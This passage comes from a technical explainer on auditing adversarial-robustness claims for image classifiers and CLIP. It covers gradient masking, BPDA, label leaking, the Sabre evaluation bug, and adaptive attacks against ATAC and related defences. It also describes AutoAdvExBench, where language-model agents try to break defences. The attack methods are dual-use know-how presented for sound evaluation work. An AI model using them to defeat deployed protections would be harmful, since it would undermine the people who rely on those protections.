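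√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a measured accuracy of 85% is about 3.6 percentage points on 100 images, 1.1 points on 1,000 and 0.36 points on 10,000.

Suppose clean accuracy is 85% on the full test set of 10,000 images, and accuracy under attack is 86% on a random 1,000 of them. If the attack corrected none of the classifier's mistakes, clean accuracy on the sample must be at least 86%. A random sample of this size would reach 86% a little under one time in five, so the excess may well be noise. If accuracy under attack were 90%, it would be more than four standard errors above the clean figure, too far to reasonably attribute to chance. This calculation does not apply if the researchers picked images by class or difficulty, or kept only those the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

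A larger sample reduces this error but does not correct for a weak attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate average performance, but sampling cannot establish the worst case.

Paired results record whether the classifier labelled each image correctly before the attack and whether it did so afterwards. Suppose it labels 850 of the 1,000 images correctly before the attack and 860 afterwards. The attack may have corrected ten errors and caused none, or corrected 70 and caused 60. Worst-case scoring, which counts only images labelled correctly both times, gives 85% in the first case and 79% in the second. Paired results show which case occurred, while the two totals alone do not. They also compare accuracy on the same images, so a difference between samples cannot explain a rise after the attack.

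Pairing also gives a more precise estimate of how the attack would change accuracy on new images. The standard error of the ten-image rise is about 0.3 points if only ten images switched between correct and incorrect, and 1.1 points if 130 did. It would be about 1.6 points if the clean and attacked figures came from separate samples of 1,000 images.

### Images modified before the attack

Some defences keep the classifier unchanged and modify the images before an attacker can reach them. The test then has two sets of unattacked images, the originals and the modified copies, and the classifier may be much more accurate on the copies.

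In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) designed patches that make objects easier to recognise. They reversed the usual attack by adjusting each patch to lower the classifier's loss on the true label. Each class has its own patch, so pictures of tigers get the "tiger" patch. On ImageNet, a patch one twentieth the size of the picture raised an ordinary network's accuracy by 26.3 points. Part of that gain comes from information about the answer, since whoever applies the patch has to know the class. Salman and colleagues concede that a designer with control of every pixel could encode the label in the picture. They tested the patches against corruptions such as fog, not against an attacker. Under attack, robust accuracy on patched pictures still cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same patched pictures, but it could be far above clean accuracy on the originals.

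Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) use the idea against attackers who intercept a picture on its way to the classifier. In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, they add a faint protective pattern to each picture before its owner uploads it. The pattern reinforces a label chosen by a separate classifier, which may be right where the target network is wrong. Protection raised the target's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.9% to 95.9%. RayS, an attack that works only by querying the target, reduced accuracy on protected images to 93.9%. A reader would miss this two-point loss by comparing the result with the original clean accuracy.

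Frosio and Kautz (2023), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, give the clearest proof that robust accuracy can exceed the undefended classifier's clean accuracy, because they report certified accuracy, which doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. They modify each image until a prover can guarantee that the classifier will label the modified copy correctly under every allowed alteration. In the version shown below, they use the true label to choose the modification.

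| Defence and dataset | Clean, original images | Clean, modified images | Robustness result on modified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 95.9% | 93.9% under RayS |
| Frosio and Kautz, MNIST | 99.08% | 99.49% | 99.30% certified |
| Frosio and Kautz, CIFAR-10 | 45.98% | 54.32% | 50.26% certified |

Both certified accuracies are higher than clean accuracy on the original images but lower than clean accuracy on the modified ones. They exceed the original clean accuracy partly because the true label was used to modify the images. When Frosio and Kautz trained a network to modify the images without seeing the label and left the classifier unchanged, certified accuracy on these two datasets never exceeded the original clean accuracy. When they also retrained the classifier, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 57.24%, above the original clean accuracy of 45.98%.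 That original figure is low because making the starting classifier certifiable had already removed much of its accuracy. The defender in the CIFAR-10 tests could also change each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the attacker's limit.

Modifying the images does not always raise clean accuracy. In *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, Moon, An and Song (2021) steer each image towards the label that the classifier already gives it, whether or not that label is correct. Misclassified images therefore stay misclassified, and the clean accuracy of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 86.72% both before and after modification. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.68% to 81.70%.

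The 81.70% figure assumes an attacker who mistakes the modified image for the original and may change it by up to 8/255. Since the defender has already changed the original by up to 8/255, the final image can differ from it by up to 16/255. Moon and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the modification, but they measured this attacker's 8/255 limit from the original image. The defender has discarded that image, so the attacker has to reconstruct it by running the modification in reverse, and any altered image more than 8/255 from the true original counts as a failure. Most attempts failed, and accuracy stayed at 86.72%, higher than against the attacker who knew less.

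The 86.72% figure satisfies the bound but depends on the original images staying secret. For at least 35% of the test images, AutoAttack had already found a perturbed version within 8/255 of the original that fooled the network. The defence did not change the network, so those versions still fool it, and an attacker who obtained the originals could use them.

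## Checking whether the attack failed

Suppose the two figures describe the same classifier, images and scoring rule. If accuracy under attack is above clean accuracy, it cannot be robust accuracy. If it is only slightly below, either the classifier resists nearly every allowed alteration or the attack missed the ones that fool it. Attacks often miss them because of gradient masking, where the defence makes gradients useless to an attack but leaves inputs that still fool the classifier. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, call masked and obfuscated gradients the most common reasons for incorrect robustness claims.

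### How a defence hides the gradient

For example, a classifier might answer "day" if a picture's average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5, and "night" otherwise. A daytime picture has a brightness of 0.52, and the attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.03. The classifier's score rises steadily with brightness, so PGD follows the gradient and lowers the brightness to 0.49, which changes the answer to "night".

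The defender adds a filter that rounds the brightness to two decimal places. The rounded value is constant except where it jumps, so its slope at 0.52 is zero. FGSM and PGD multiply their step by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so both attacks return the original picture. The classifier appears to withstand them, even though a brightness of 0.49 is still within the budget and still produces the answer "night".

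Gradients can vanish without any filter. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on the probabilities that the network assigns to each label. With two labels, of which the first is true, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's two scores is

(p₁ − 1, p₂)

If the network is so confident that the computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1 and 0, both terms are zero. The gradient for each pixel is a product that includes these terms, so it is zero too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two networks trained on voting data, which often gave exactly these probabilities, and attributes the problem to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. It fixes the problem with a modified version of one of AutoAttack's losses, which uses the scores instead of the probabilities.

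A gradient can also be non-zero but useless. In one AutoAdvExBench run, a language model had to supply a gradient for an operation that had none, and wrote code that returned the sum of the input pixels. An attack can follow such a gradient for thousands of steps without getting closer to a wrong answer. Training against FGSM alone can have a similar effect, because the network may learn gradients that point in unhelpful directions around each image.

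An attacker who knows about the filter can work around it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real filter when computing the classifier's answer but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. If the filter changes its input only slightly, the substitute can be the identity, which returns its input unchanged. In the brightness example, this restores the original slope, and PGD reaches 0.49 again.

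Masking tends to produce an accuracy at or slightly below the clean figure, because a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged and a useless one acts roughly like random noise. Accuracy well above the clean figure requires an attack that corrects errors. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found one way this happens. The evaluation of Sen and colleagues' defence pushed each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label. When the prediction was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. Label leaking, covered in the next section, is another cause.

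### The Sabre case

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defence that filters an input's frequencies and reconstructs the input before classification. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. On Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of spoken words, it reported 83.57% accuracy with no attack. Three of its other figures, including the one at ε = 0.5 already mentioned, are impossible or implausible as robust accuracy.

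| Reported accuracy | What is wrong with it as robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 91.21% under FGSM, Speech Commands | Exceeds clean accuracy by 7.64 points |
| 95.68% under 20-step PGD, Speech Commands | Exceeds clean accuracy by 12.11 points, and the stronger attack did less damage than FGSM |
| About 92.66% at ε = 0.5 | Exceeds the share of the largest class, unless one class makes up over 92% of the test set |

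With no attack, the classifier was wrong on 16.43% of the recordings. If the PGD figure covers the same recordings, PGD must have corrected the classifier's errors on at least 12.11% of them, nearly three quarters of the original errors, and an attacker would have done better by submitting the original recordings.

Given these figures, Sabre's robust accuracy on Speech Commands could still have been anything from 0% to 83.57%, and only a working attack could narrow that range. Carlini took the figures as signs of gradient masking, looked for the cause in the published code and found a bug in the evaluation that had left the attack without a usable gradient. After Carlini fixed the bug, the same kind of attack succeeded every time.

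| Version of the code | Carlini's change | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | Corrected one line of the evaluation | 0% |
| Revision with a new defence component | Changed one more line, to get past a second bug | Below baseline levels |
| Further revision, after Carlini's paper appeared | Commented out one line while computing the attack | 0% |

An attacker can remove a line of the defence to compute an alteration, since any method of computing it is allowed. The attack succeeds if the altered input stays within the budget and the complete defended classifier misclassifies it. Leaving out an operation that blocks the gradient is the same idea as BPDA with the identity as the substitute.

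If an attack reduces accuracy to 0%, robust accuracy is exactly zero for that version of the classifier on that test, because it cannot be higher than the accuracy under attack or below zero. A higher result gives only an upper bound.

Diallo and Patras responded to the first break by modifying the defence and adding a component that their paper had not described. The new version deserved its own evaluation, since breaking one program does not prove that every program built on the same idea will fail. Carlini tested the revisions, and each needed a new change to the attack. But later revisions cannot validate the figures in the published paper, which describe the original defence. Carlini posted the first version of the critique on 6 May 2024 and the revised one three weeks later, on 27 May.

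### Tests to run before trusting an attack

Sabre's results showed unusually clear signs that the attack had failed. Most failed attacks leave robust accuracy below clean accuracy, so checking the bound doesn't detect them, and evaluators need other tests. Carlini and colleagues collected a set of these tests in their 2019 guide. Nearly all of them compare two attacks, one of which should be at least as strong as the other.

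An evaluator can double the number of PGD steps and see whether accuracy falls further. If it does, the first run had not converged and overestimated robust accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though some defences have needed a million. PGD should also lower accuracy at least as much as single-step FGSM does, and Sabre's Speech Commands results fail this test.

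A flat curve of accuracy against attack steps doesn't show that the attack worked, because an attack with a zero gradient also produces one. A falling curve is good evidence that the gradient is useful, but the attack may have stopped too early. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes OPL, a randomised defence with 86.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy falls with every increase in PGD steps and reaches 76.10% after 100. The paper treats the steady fall as reassuring because the attack keeps finding new inputs that fool the classifier. But if accuracy is still falling at 100 steps, more steps could lower it below 76.10%.

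**Larger budgets.** An evaluator can check that accuracy never rises with ε, and can also remove the limit on ε. Accuracy should then reach zero, since the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. If an unlimited attack fails on some images, the evaluator is applying it incorrectly. The voting study found a milder sign of a faulty attack on VGG-16, an older image network, where the results of AutoAttack's version of PGD did not change consistently in one direction as ε increased. The known ceiling on accuracy at ε = 0.5 provides another check.

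The random noise test needs no gradient and almost no programming. The evaluator tries at least 10,000 random alterations of each image within the budget. If any of them fools the classifier on an image where PGD failed, PGD missed an adversarial example.

An evaluator learns very little when random noise fails to fool the classifier, because the inputs that fool it can be extremely rare among those allowed. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, whereas an attacker with a good gradient may find one directly.

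**Attacks without gradients.** Some attacks rely only on how the classifier's confidence changes as the input changes. Others, such as the Boundary Attack, use only the final label, so they still work if the defence hides or rounds its confidence values. These attacks are slow, often needing over 100,000 queries, and a gradient attack with full access to the classifier should succeed more often. If it succeeds less often, the gradient is probably masked. The evaluator should compare the attacks image by image, because the average success rates can be as expected even when the gradient attack fails on many images where the other attack succeeds.

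Square Attack leaves OPL with 81.81% accuracy and a version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers leaves it with 76.63%, which is the expected order. This order is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary network because, as Carlini and colleagues warn, randomness also hinders gradient-free attacks.

Another way to avoid using the defended classifier's gradient is a transfer attack, which computes alterations on a similar model and submits them to the defended one. When a defence adds a layer to an existing network, the undefended network is a natural substitute. The transfer tests on OPL used a ResNet-50 as the substitute, and the paper concludes from them that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further. So although OPL looks sound on the gradient-free comparison, its reported robust accuracy may be too high.

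**Adaptive attacks.** The tests so far use ready-made attacks, which their designers tuned on other defences. An adaptive attack is designed to overcome the reason those attacks fail. BPDA, for example, does this for a filter with no usable gradient. If the defence uses randomness, the evaluator first fixes the random choice and checks that the attack works, then restores the randomness and averages the gradient over many draws.

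Evaluators can also remove the protective parts of a defence and attack what remains. The attack should easily succeed against the undefended network. If the network still appears robust, something else in the code is blocking the attack. Evaluators who write a new attack can test it on defences that other researchers have already broken.

Carlini and colleagues stress that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. The tests can expose a bad attack, but a completely ineffective defence could still pass every item, so passing does not prove that the attack was good. Some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not meet all the items.

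### Planting an example for the attack to find

In all of these tests, when an attack fails on an image, nobody knows whether a fooling input existed. Zimmermann and colleagues remove that uncertainty by changing the classifier so that a fooling input does exist, then running the defense paper's own attack on it. They call this the binarization test because the modified classifier has only two labels.

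For an ordinary network, the test uses every layer except the last as a feature extractor, f*, which turns an image into a list of numbers. It then runs these steps for each test image x.

1. Draw random pictures well inside the allowed distance ε from x, and give them and x itself the label 0.
2. Draw other pictures at distance exactly ε from x, and give them the label 1.
3. Run all of them through f* and train a new last layer, g, to separate the two groups.
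4. Check that g separates them perfectly, and skip the image if it does not.
5. Attack the new classifier, h(x) = g(f*(x)), with the method from the original evaluation.

Since h labels x as 0 and the pictures at distance ε as 1, each of those pictures is a fooling input within the budget. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds a fooling input, whether or not it is one of the planted pictures. Because the test keeps f*, it also keeps most features of the defence that might obstruct an attack.

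Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, counting a score of at least 0.95 as a pass. Eleven of the original evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, so the two still unbroken were the interesting cases.

The first was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its attack scored 0.04, so it missed the fooling inputs on 96% of the images. The cause was batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's internal values using averages collected during training. The evaluation code kept updating these averages during the attack, so the classifier changed as the attack ran. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy dropped to at most 1%.

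The bound gave no hint of this fault, because a robust accuracy of 60.15% is unremarkable.

The second unbroken defence, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector to reject suspicious inputs, but its evaluation had attacked only the classifier. For such defences the test has two forms, one requiring the attack to avoid detection and the other requiring it to trigger detection. An attack that targets only the classifier should struggle with at least one. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on these forms. An adaptive attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

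Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One attacked Sen and colleagues' defence using the predicted label instead of the true one. The modified classifier is always right on the original image, so the two labels match and the mistake has no effect. In the other, the planted inputs were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder. They therefore recommend reporting the random success rate beside the attack's score.

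An attack that fails the test provides no good evidence that a defence is strong, but its failure doesn't prove that the defence is weak either. Four of the later attacks that broke defences still scored below 0.95, which suggests that better attacks exist. On a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under AutoAttack's version of PGD and 0.71% under FAB. An evaluator who stopped at 8.16% would still have overestimated robust accuracy by more than seven points.

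### Automating the checks

Running every test by hand takes time, so researchers have begun to automate them. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, describes a framework that screens a defence for gradient masking before starting the attacks that need more compute. Talluri reports that, among models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 92% of the configurations the screen flagged did have masked gradients. That figure accounts for false alarms but does not measure how many cases of masking the screen missed, which matters more when deciding whether to trust a defence it did not flag.

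AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can break defences on their own. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Its agent first runs the defence correctly, then makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and extends the attack to PGD. An attack counts as successful if it cuts accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy.

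With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the model never found the right repair. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence of what current models can do.

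An agent's success is strong evidence because anyone can run the defence on the altered images and count the errors. Its failure is much weaker evidence, since masking can defeat an agent just as it defeats a person. An agent that returned every image unchanged would leave average accuracy on this benchmark at 85.8%, the average clean accuracy.

*Claudini* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, argues that a credible defence should now, at minimum, survive attacks designed by autonomous research agents. The same standard makes sense for image classifiers, where it is even easier to check whether an attack succeeded, though meeting it is not enough to show that a defence is robust.

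Bugs in attack code can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* examines a published attack on a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. The attack was supposed to stay within 8/255, but its code allowed changes of up to 160/255. With the limit enforced, the defence kept some of its robustness. A reader checking a claimed break should therefore measure the largest change in the saved images before rerunning the defence on them.

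## When the attack gives away the correct label

Suppose someone tosses a coin for every picture in a collection and records heads or tails as its label. The pictures hold no information about the labels, so no classifier's expected clean accuracy can exceed 50%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the top left pixel of every picture has the value 100.

An attack may change any pixel value by up to 8. It raises the top left pixel from 100 to 108 if the label is heads and lowers it to 92 if the label is tails. A defence that answers "heads" when that pixel is at least 100 and "tails" otherwise has 100% accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy is 50%, because nothing in the original pictures separates heads from tails.

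An attacker who leaves the pictures alone brings accuracy back to 50%, the clean accuracy, so robust accuracy can be no higher than that. An attacker who knows the defence can lower accuracy to 0% by sending the false signal, 92 for heads and 108 for tails, so the defence's robust accuracy is zero.

The original attack helped the defence because it used the true label. Suppose instead that an attack A uses only the picture x and the classifier f. Then f(A(x)) is itself a classifier of the original picture, so its expected accuracy cannot exceed that of the best possible classifier on unaltered pictures, which is 50% here. It can still exceed the clean accuracy of f if f is a poor classifier and the alteration helps it. If the attack uses the true label, the 50% limit no longer applies.

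### Networks trained on one-step attacks

Networks can learn such a code without anyone intending it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained the image network Inception v3 on ImageNet, with adversarial examples computed from the current network making up half of each training batch. They trained one version on FGSM examples, which are computed using the true label. They trained another on a one-step attack that moves the picture towards the label the network gives the lowest probability, without using the true label. They then tested each version on the 50,000 validation images, using the same kind of attack it was trained on.

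| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At 8/255, FGSM raised accuracy by 12.1 points, so it corrected more than half of the network's original errors. Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. By their definition, an image leaks its label if the network classifies it correctly after an attack that uses the true label, but wrongly after a corresponding attack that does not. They think one-step attacks change images so simply and predictably that a network can learn to recognise the change.

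A shorter training run supports this explanation. In it, Kurakin and colleagues also tried a version of FGSM that replaces the true label with the network's own prediction, so the alteration carries no information about the correct label beyond that prediction. The two versions produce identical alterations whenever the prediction is right. Yet a network trained on the true-label version scored 85.3% on ordinary FGSM examples at 8/255, while one trained on the predicted-label version scored 40.9%, barely above the 37.9% of a network with no adversarial training.

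The effect disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because many small steps produce more varied changes. But a network that doesn't leak labels can still be vulnerable. The network trained on the least likely label showed no leak and kept about 73% accuracy against its own one-step attack at 8/255, but an iterative version of the same attack cut the accuracy of a network trained this way to 3.0%.

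Label leaking can also be too rare to raise robust accuracy above clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. The attack caused many more errors than that, so accuracy still fell and nobody had noticed the leak.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) offers a different explanation. Its 110-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10 with the least-likely-label attack, so the training examples never encoded the true label. FGSM still raised the network's accuracy from 92.3% on clean images to 95.2% at 16/255. The network therefore cannot have learned to infer the true label from FGSM's alterations by training on them.

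In a smaller network trained the same way, the correlation between the gradient at each original image and the gradient at its altered copy turned slightly negative when the alteration was between about 1/255 and 3/255. Once the correlation is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss. FGSM computes the gradient once and moves the full distance in one step, so it can cross a narrow ridge of high loss and land where the correct label is more likely than before. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each step and can stay near the top of the ridge.

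The evidence for this account is only suggestive, because Na and colleagues averaged the correlations over 128 images, and the negative values were small and appeared at only some perturbation budgets. The two explanations are also compatible, because FGSM uses the true label to choose its direction at test time, and the label can therefore enter the altered image whether or not the network has learned to decode it.

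Under both accounts, an iterative attack should lower accuracy much further. Iterative FGSM reduced the 110-layer network's accuracy to 9.2% at a budget of only 4/255. Robust accuracy never rises with the budget, so it is at most 9.2% at 16/255, where the network scored 95.2% against one-step FGSM.

Kurakin and colleagues advised evaluators to avoid attacks that use the true label, and suggested using the predicted label instead. That removes the leak but can create a different error. In the evaluation of Sen and colleagues' defence, pushing misclassified images away from their predicted labels sometimes made the classifier label them correctly. Knowing the true label weakens an attack only if the attack uses it in a way that the defence can reverse, since an attacker can always ignore it.

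### Correcting CLIP's embeddings

Iterative attacks can leak labels too when the defence looks for the direction in which the attack moved the input. The clearest examples are recent defences for CLIP. CLIP converts a picture and a set of captions, such as "a photo of a dog", into lists of numbers called embeddings. It then picks the caption whose embedding points in the direction closest to the picture's. An attack on the picture moves its embedding away from the correct caption's.

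Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, try to undo that movement without retraining CLIP. Their defence, also called ATAC, processes each input as follows.

1. It makes five extra views of the picture: a mirror image and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in each direction.
2. It computes the drift dᵢ between the embedding of the picture and the embedding of each view, and the average drift d̄.
3. It measures how well the drifts agree, using the average cosine τ = (1/5) Σ cos(dᵢ, d̄). A cosine is 1 for two drifts in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.
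4. If τ exceeds 0.85, it shifts the picture's embedding along the average drift, by seven times that drift's length. Otherwise it leaves the embedding alone.

The threshold relies on how a picture's embedding moves when the picture is rotated. A clean picture's embedding drifts in various directions, but an attacked picture's drifts line up, because rotation partly undoes the attack and moves the embedding back toward where it was before.

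Su and Balogh tested ATAC on 13 datasets, using a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 computed against undefended CLIP. On Country211, where the task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in, ATAC scored 16.45% on clean images and 65.55% under attack. On FGVC Aircraft, which covers 100 aircraft models, it scored 19.65% on clean images and 50.02% under attack. Its average accuracy over all 13 datasets was 60.20% on clean images and 80.94% under attack.

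On Country211, the attack must have changed predictions from wrong to right on at least 49.1% of all images, which is well over half of ATAC's original errors. A small amount of added noise could not improve accuracy that much unless it contained information about the correct labels. ATAC's robust accuracy on this dataset is at most 16.45%.

Accuracy also rose with the attack budget. On Country211 it rose from 30.14% at 1/255 to 65.55% at 4/255. On CIFAR-10 it reached 98.25% at 127.5/255, half the pixel range, where robust accuracy cannot exceed about 10%. Su and Balogh ran this last test to study the leak, not to claim robustness.

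The ATAC paper acknowledges that researchers generally consider it impossible for robust accuracy to exceed clean accuracy, and it attributes the excess to the attack's objective. Untargeted PGD raises the loss on the true label, so it pushes the embedding away from the true class along what the paper calls the "path of least resistance". ATAC estimates that direction and reverses it. If this explanation is right, ATAC should do worse against attacks that use the true label less.

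They tried three such attacks. One stops as soon as CLIP gives a wrong answer, so it makes smaller changes. Another ignores labels and moves the embedding as far as possible. The third, a targeted attack, pulls the picture towards a chosen wrong label.

| Dataset | ATAC, clean | Ordinary PGD | Stopped early | No labels | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.39% | 91.80% | 59.70% | 54.95% | 53.50% |
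| CIFAR-100 | 52.65% | 86.27% | 44.52% | 21.52% | 18.02% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 19.65% | 50.02% | 18.96% | 10.56% | 8.28% |
| DTD (textures) | 38.46% | 76.06% | 49.73% | 23.09% | 19.95% |

The results fit the explanation well. The attack without labels is especially informative because it causes large shifts, which give ATAC a strong drift to reverse, but reversing it no longer leads reliably to the true class. Su and Balogh say the excess over clean accuracy disappears completely in these tests, but their table has one exception, on DTD, where ATAC still scored 11 points above its clean accuracy when the attack stopped early.

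A targeted attack reveals some information about the correct label, because its target is always a wrong label. Ruling out one label reveals very little when there are 100 classes, but when there are only two it identifies the correct label, so in the coin-flip example a targeted attack would leak exactly as much as an untargeted one.

The targeted results also shrink ATAC's lead over earlier defences. Under ordinary PGD, ATAC beat the previous best method, R-TPT, by nearly 50 points on average. R-TPT adjusts CLIP's captions for each input. On the six datasets that Su and Balogh used for the targeted attack, ATAC averaged 35.44% under that attack, while R-TPT had averaged about 32.6% under ordinary PGD. ATAC was ahead on three datasets and behind on three. The comparison is incomplete because R-TPT was not tested against the targeted attack.

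### Attacks designed against ATAC

Su and Balogh also designed two adaptive attacks. ATAC's threshold switches the correction on or off abruptly, so it provides no useful gradient for an attack. They therefore replaced it with a steep but smooth curve while computing the alteration. Their "Avoid" attack fools plain CLIP while making the drifts disagree, which keeps the correction off. Their "Lure" attack searches for an alteration that triggers the correction but still gives a wrong answer afterwards. It corresponds to sending the false signal in the coin-flip example.

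| Dataset | Ordinary PGD | Avoid | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.27% | 11.25% | 5.83% |
| Caltech256 | 90.86% | 47.50% | 15.83% |
| OxfordPets | 87.46% | 45.83% | 10.83% |
| StanfordCars | 70.80% | 18.33% | 4.17% |
| EuroSAT | 66.57% | 9.17% | 6.25% |
| DTD | 76.06% | 15.42% | 3.33% |

Lure did better than Avoid on every dataset. Su and Balogh suggest that this is because raising the loss on the true label, as Avoid does, tends to produce the aligned drifts that switch the correction on.

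Su and Balogh describe ATAC's remaining accuracy as nontrivial and note that it exceeds that of TTC, an earlier counterattack defence that adds its own small alteration to the input to push the embedding away from where the attack left it. TTC's accuracy fell below 5% on all six datasets under attacks adapted to it. But both adaptive attacks on ATAC, Lure and Avoid, ran for only ten steps, while gradient attacks often need 100 or more to converge. Su and Balogh also report the two attacks separately, so an attacker who picked the better one for each image might reduce accuracy further. ATAC's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is at most 5.83%, far below both the 86.27% under ordinary PGD and the 52.65% that its clean accuracy alone would allow.

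### An experiment with and without the attack

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, measured the leak in a related family of defences. These defences make several noisy copies of a picture and average their embeddings to get an anchor, which should be more stable than the embedding of the attacked picture. They then move the picture's embedding f towards the anchor, and usually past it:

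corrected embedding = f + α (anchor − f)

With α = 1 the result is the anchor itself, and with a larger α it lies beyond. AOM, a 2025 defence by Tong and colleagues, applies this correction to every input, with α = 1.2 and a fixed amount of noise. Defend-CLIP, published by Brahma and Biswas in 2026, uses the same correction but only on inputs that look attacked. To decide, it compares how far weak noise and stronger noise move the embedding:

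r = (drift under stronger noise − drift under weak noise) / drift under weak noise

Attacked embeddings tend to hold still under weak noise and move a lot under stronger noise, so they have a high r.

Malik and colleagues attacked all of the roughly 142,600 images in 12 datasets, including those that CLIP had already misclassified. They computed the attacks against undefended CLIP, whose clean accuracy averages 66.5%, and then applied the correction with a range of settings. With α = 2.4, accuracy reached 73.5% at 1/255, 81.9% at 4/255, 80.6% at 8/255 and 85.3% at 16/255. At their peak, the attack and correction together turned about two thirds of CLIP's original errors into correct answers.

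As a control, they ran the same misclassified images through the correction without attacking them first. Hardly any were then classified correctly. The correction alone therefore doesn't fix CLIP's ordinary mistakes, and the improvement depends on the attack.

The control does not show which property of the attack matters, since any large shift might have the same effect. Su and Balogh's attack without labels helps to settle this, at least for ATAC. It also shifted embeddings a long way, but accuracy under that attack fell below clean accuracy.

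Malik and colleagues then rescored their results, giving credit only for images that undefended CLIP had labelled correctly before the attack. No setting now exceeded 66.5%, which was certain in advance because only 66.5% of the images could earn credit. The size of the change is more informative, as it shows that the leak had added 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255 for Defend-CLIP at its published settings.

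### Two versions of the corrected protocol

The paper introduces a defence, also called ReACT-CLIP, which uses r to choose the amount of noise for each input and sets α to 2. Its main results are supposed to be free of label leaking, but the paper describes the corrected protocol in two slightly different ways.

According to the description of the experiments, images that CLIP gets wrong go through the defence unaltered and count as correct if the defence labels them correctly. The rescoring never counts these images as correct.

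The difference matters for defences that fix some of CLIP's ordinary errors. DOC, another counterattack defence, labels 53.11% of EuroSAT's satellite pictures correctly without an attack, compared with 42.59% for undefended CLIP, so it must correct CLIP's mistakes on at least 10.5% of the pictures. If the attack left those pictures unaltered and they counted towards the score, DOC's accuracy under attack could hardly fall far below 10.5%. The reported figure at 16/255 is 2.32%, which fits the stricter rule.

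A result on STL10, a set of 8,000 object photographs, suggests the opposite. ReACT-CLIP scores 96.43% under 100 steps of PGD at 16/255, while undefended CLIP has a clean accuracy of 96.40%. The excess is only two or three images and has no practical importance, but it could not occur under the stricter rule. The published figures therefore do not consistently follow either rule.

### What the remedy leaves in place

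Malik and colleagues correctly state that a defended model cannot be more accurate under attack than it is on clean data. However, they enforce the clean accuracy of undefended CLIP as the limit, rather than the defended model's own clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, undefended CLIP has a clean accuracy of 85.05%, but AOM's is only 55.10% because AOM also moves the embeddings of clean pictures. Under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, AOM scores 83.38%. That is within the limit set by undefended CLIP's clean accuracy, but it is 28 points above AOM's own clean accuracy, which is the most AOM's robust accuracy can be.

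Worst-case scoring would give between 38.5% and 55.1%. The lower figure is the smallest possible overlap between 55.10% and 83.38% of the images, and narrowing the range would require image-by-image results. The problem extends beyond CIFAR-10, since AOM scores above its clean accuracy on all 12 datasets under ten steps of PGD at 1/255.

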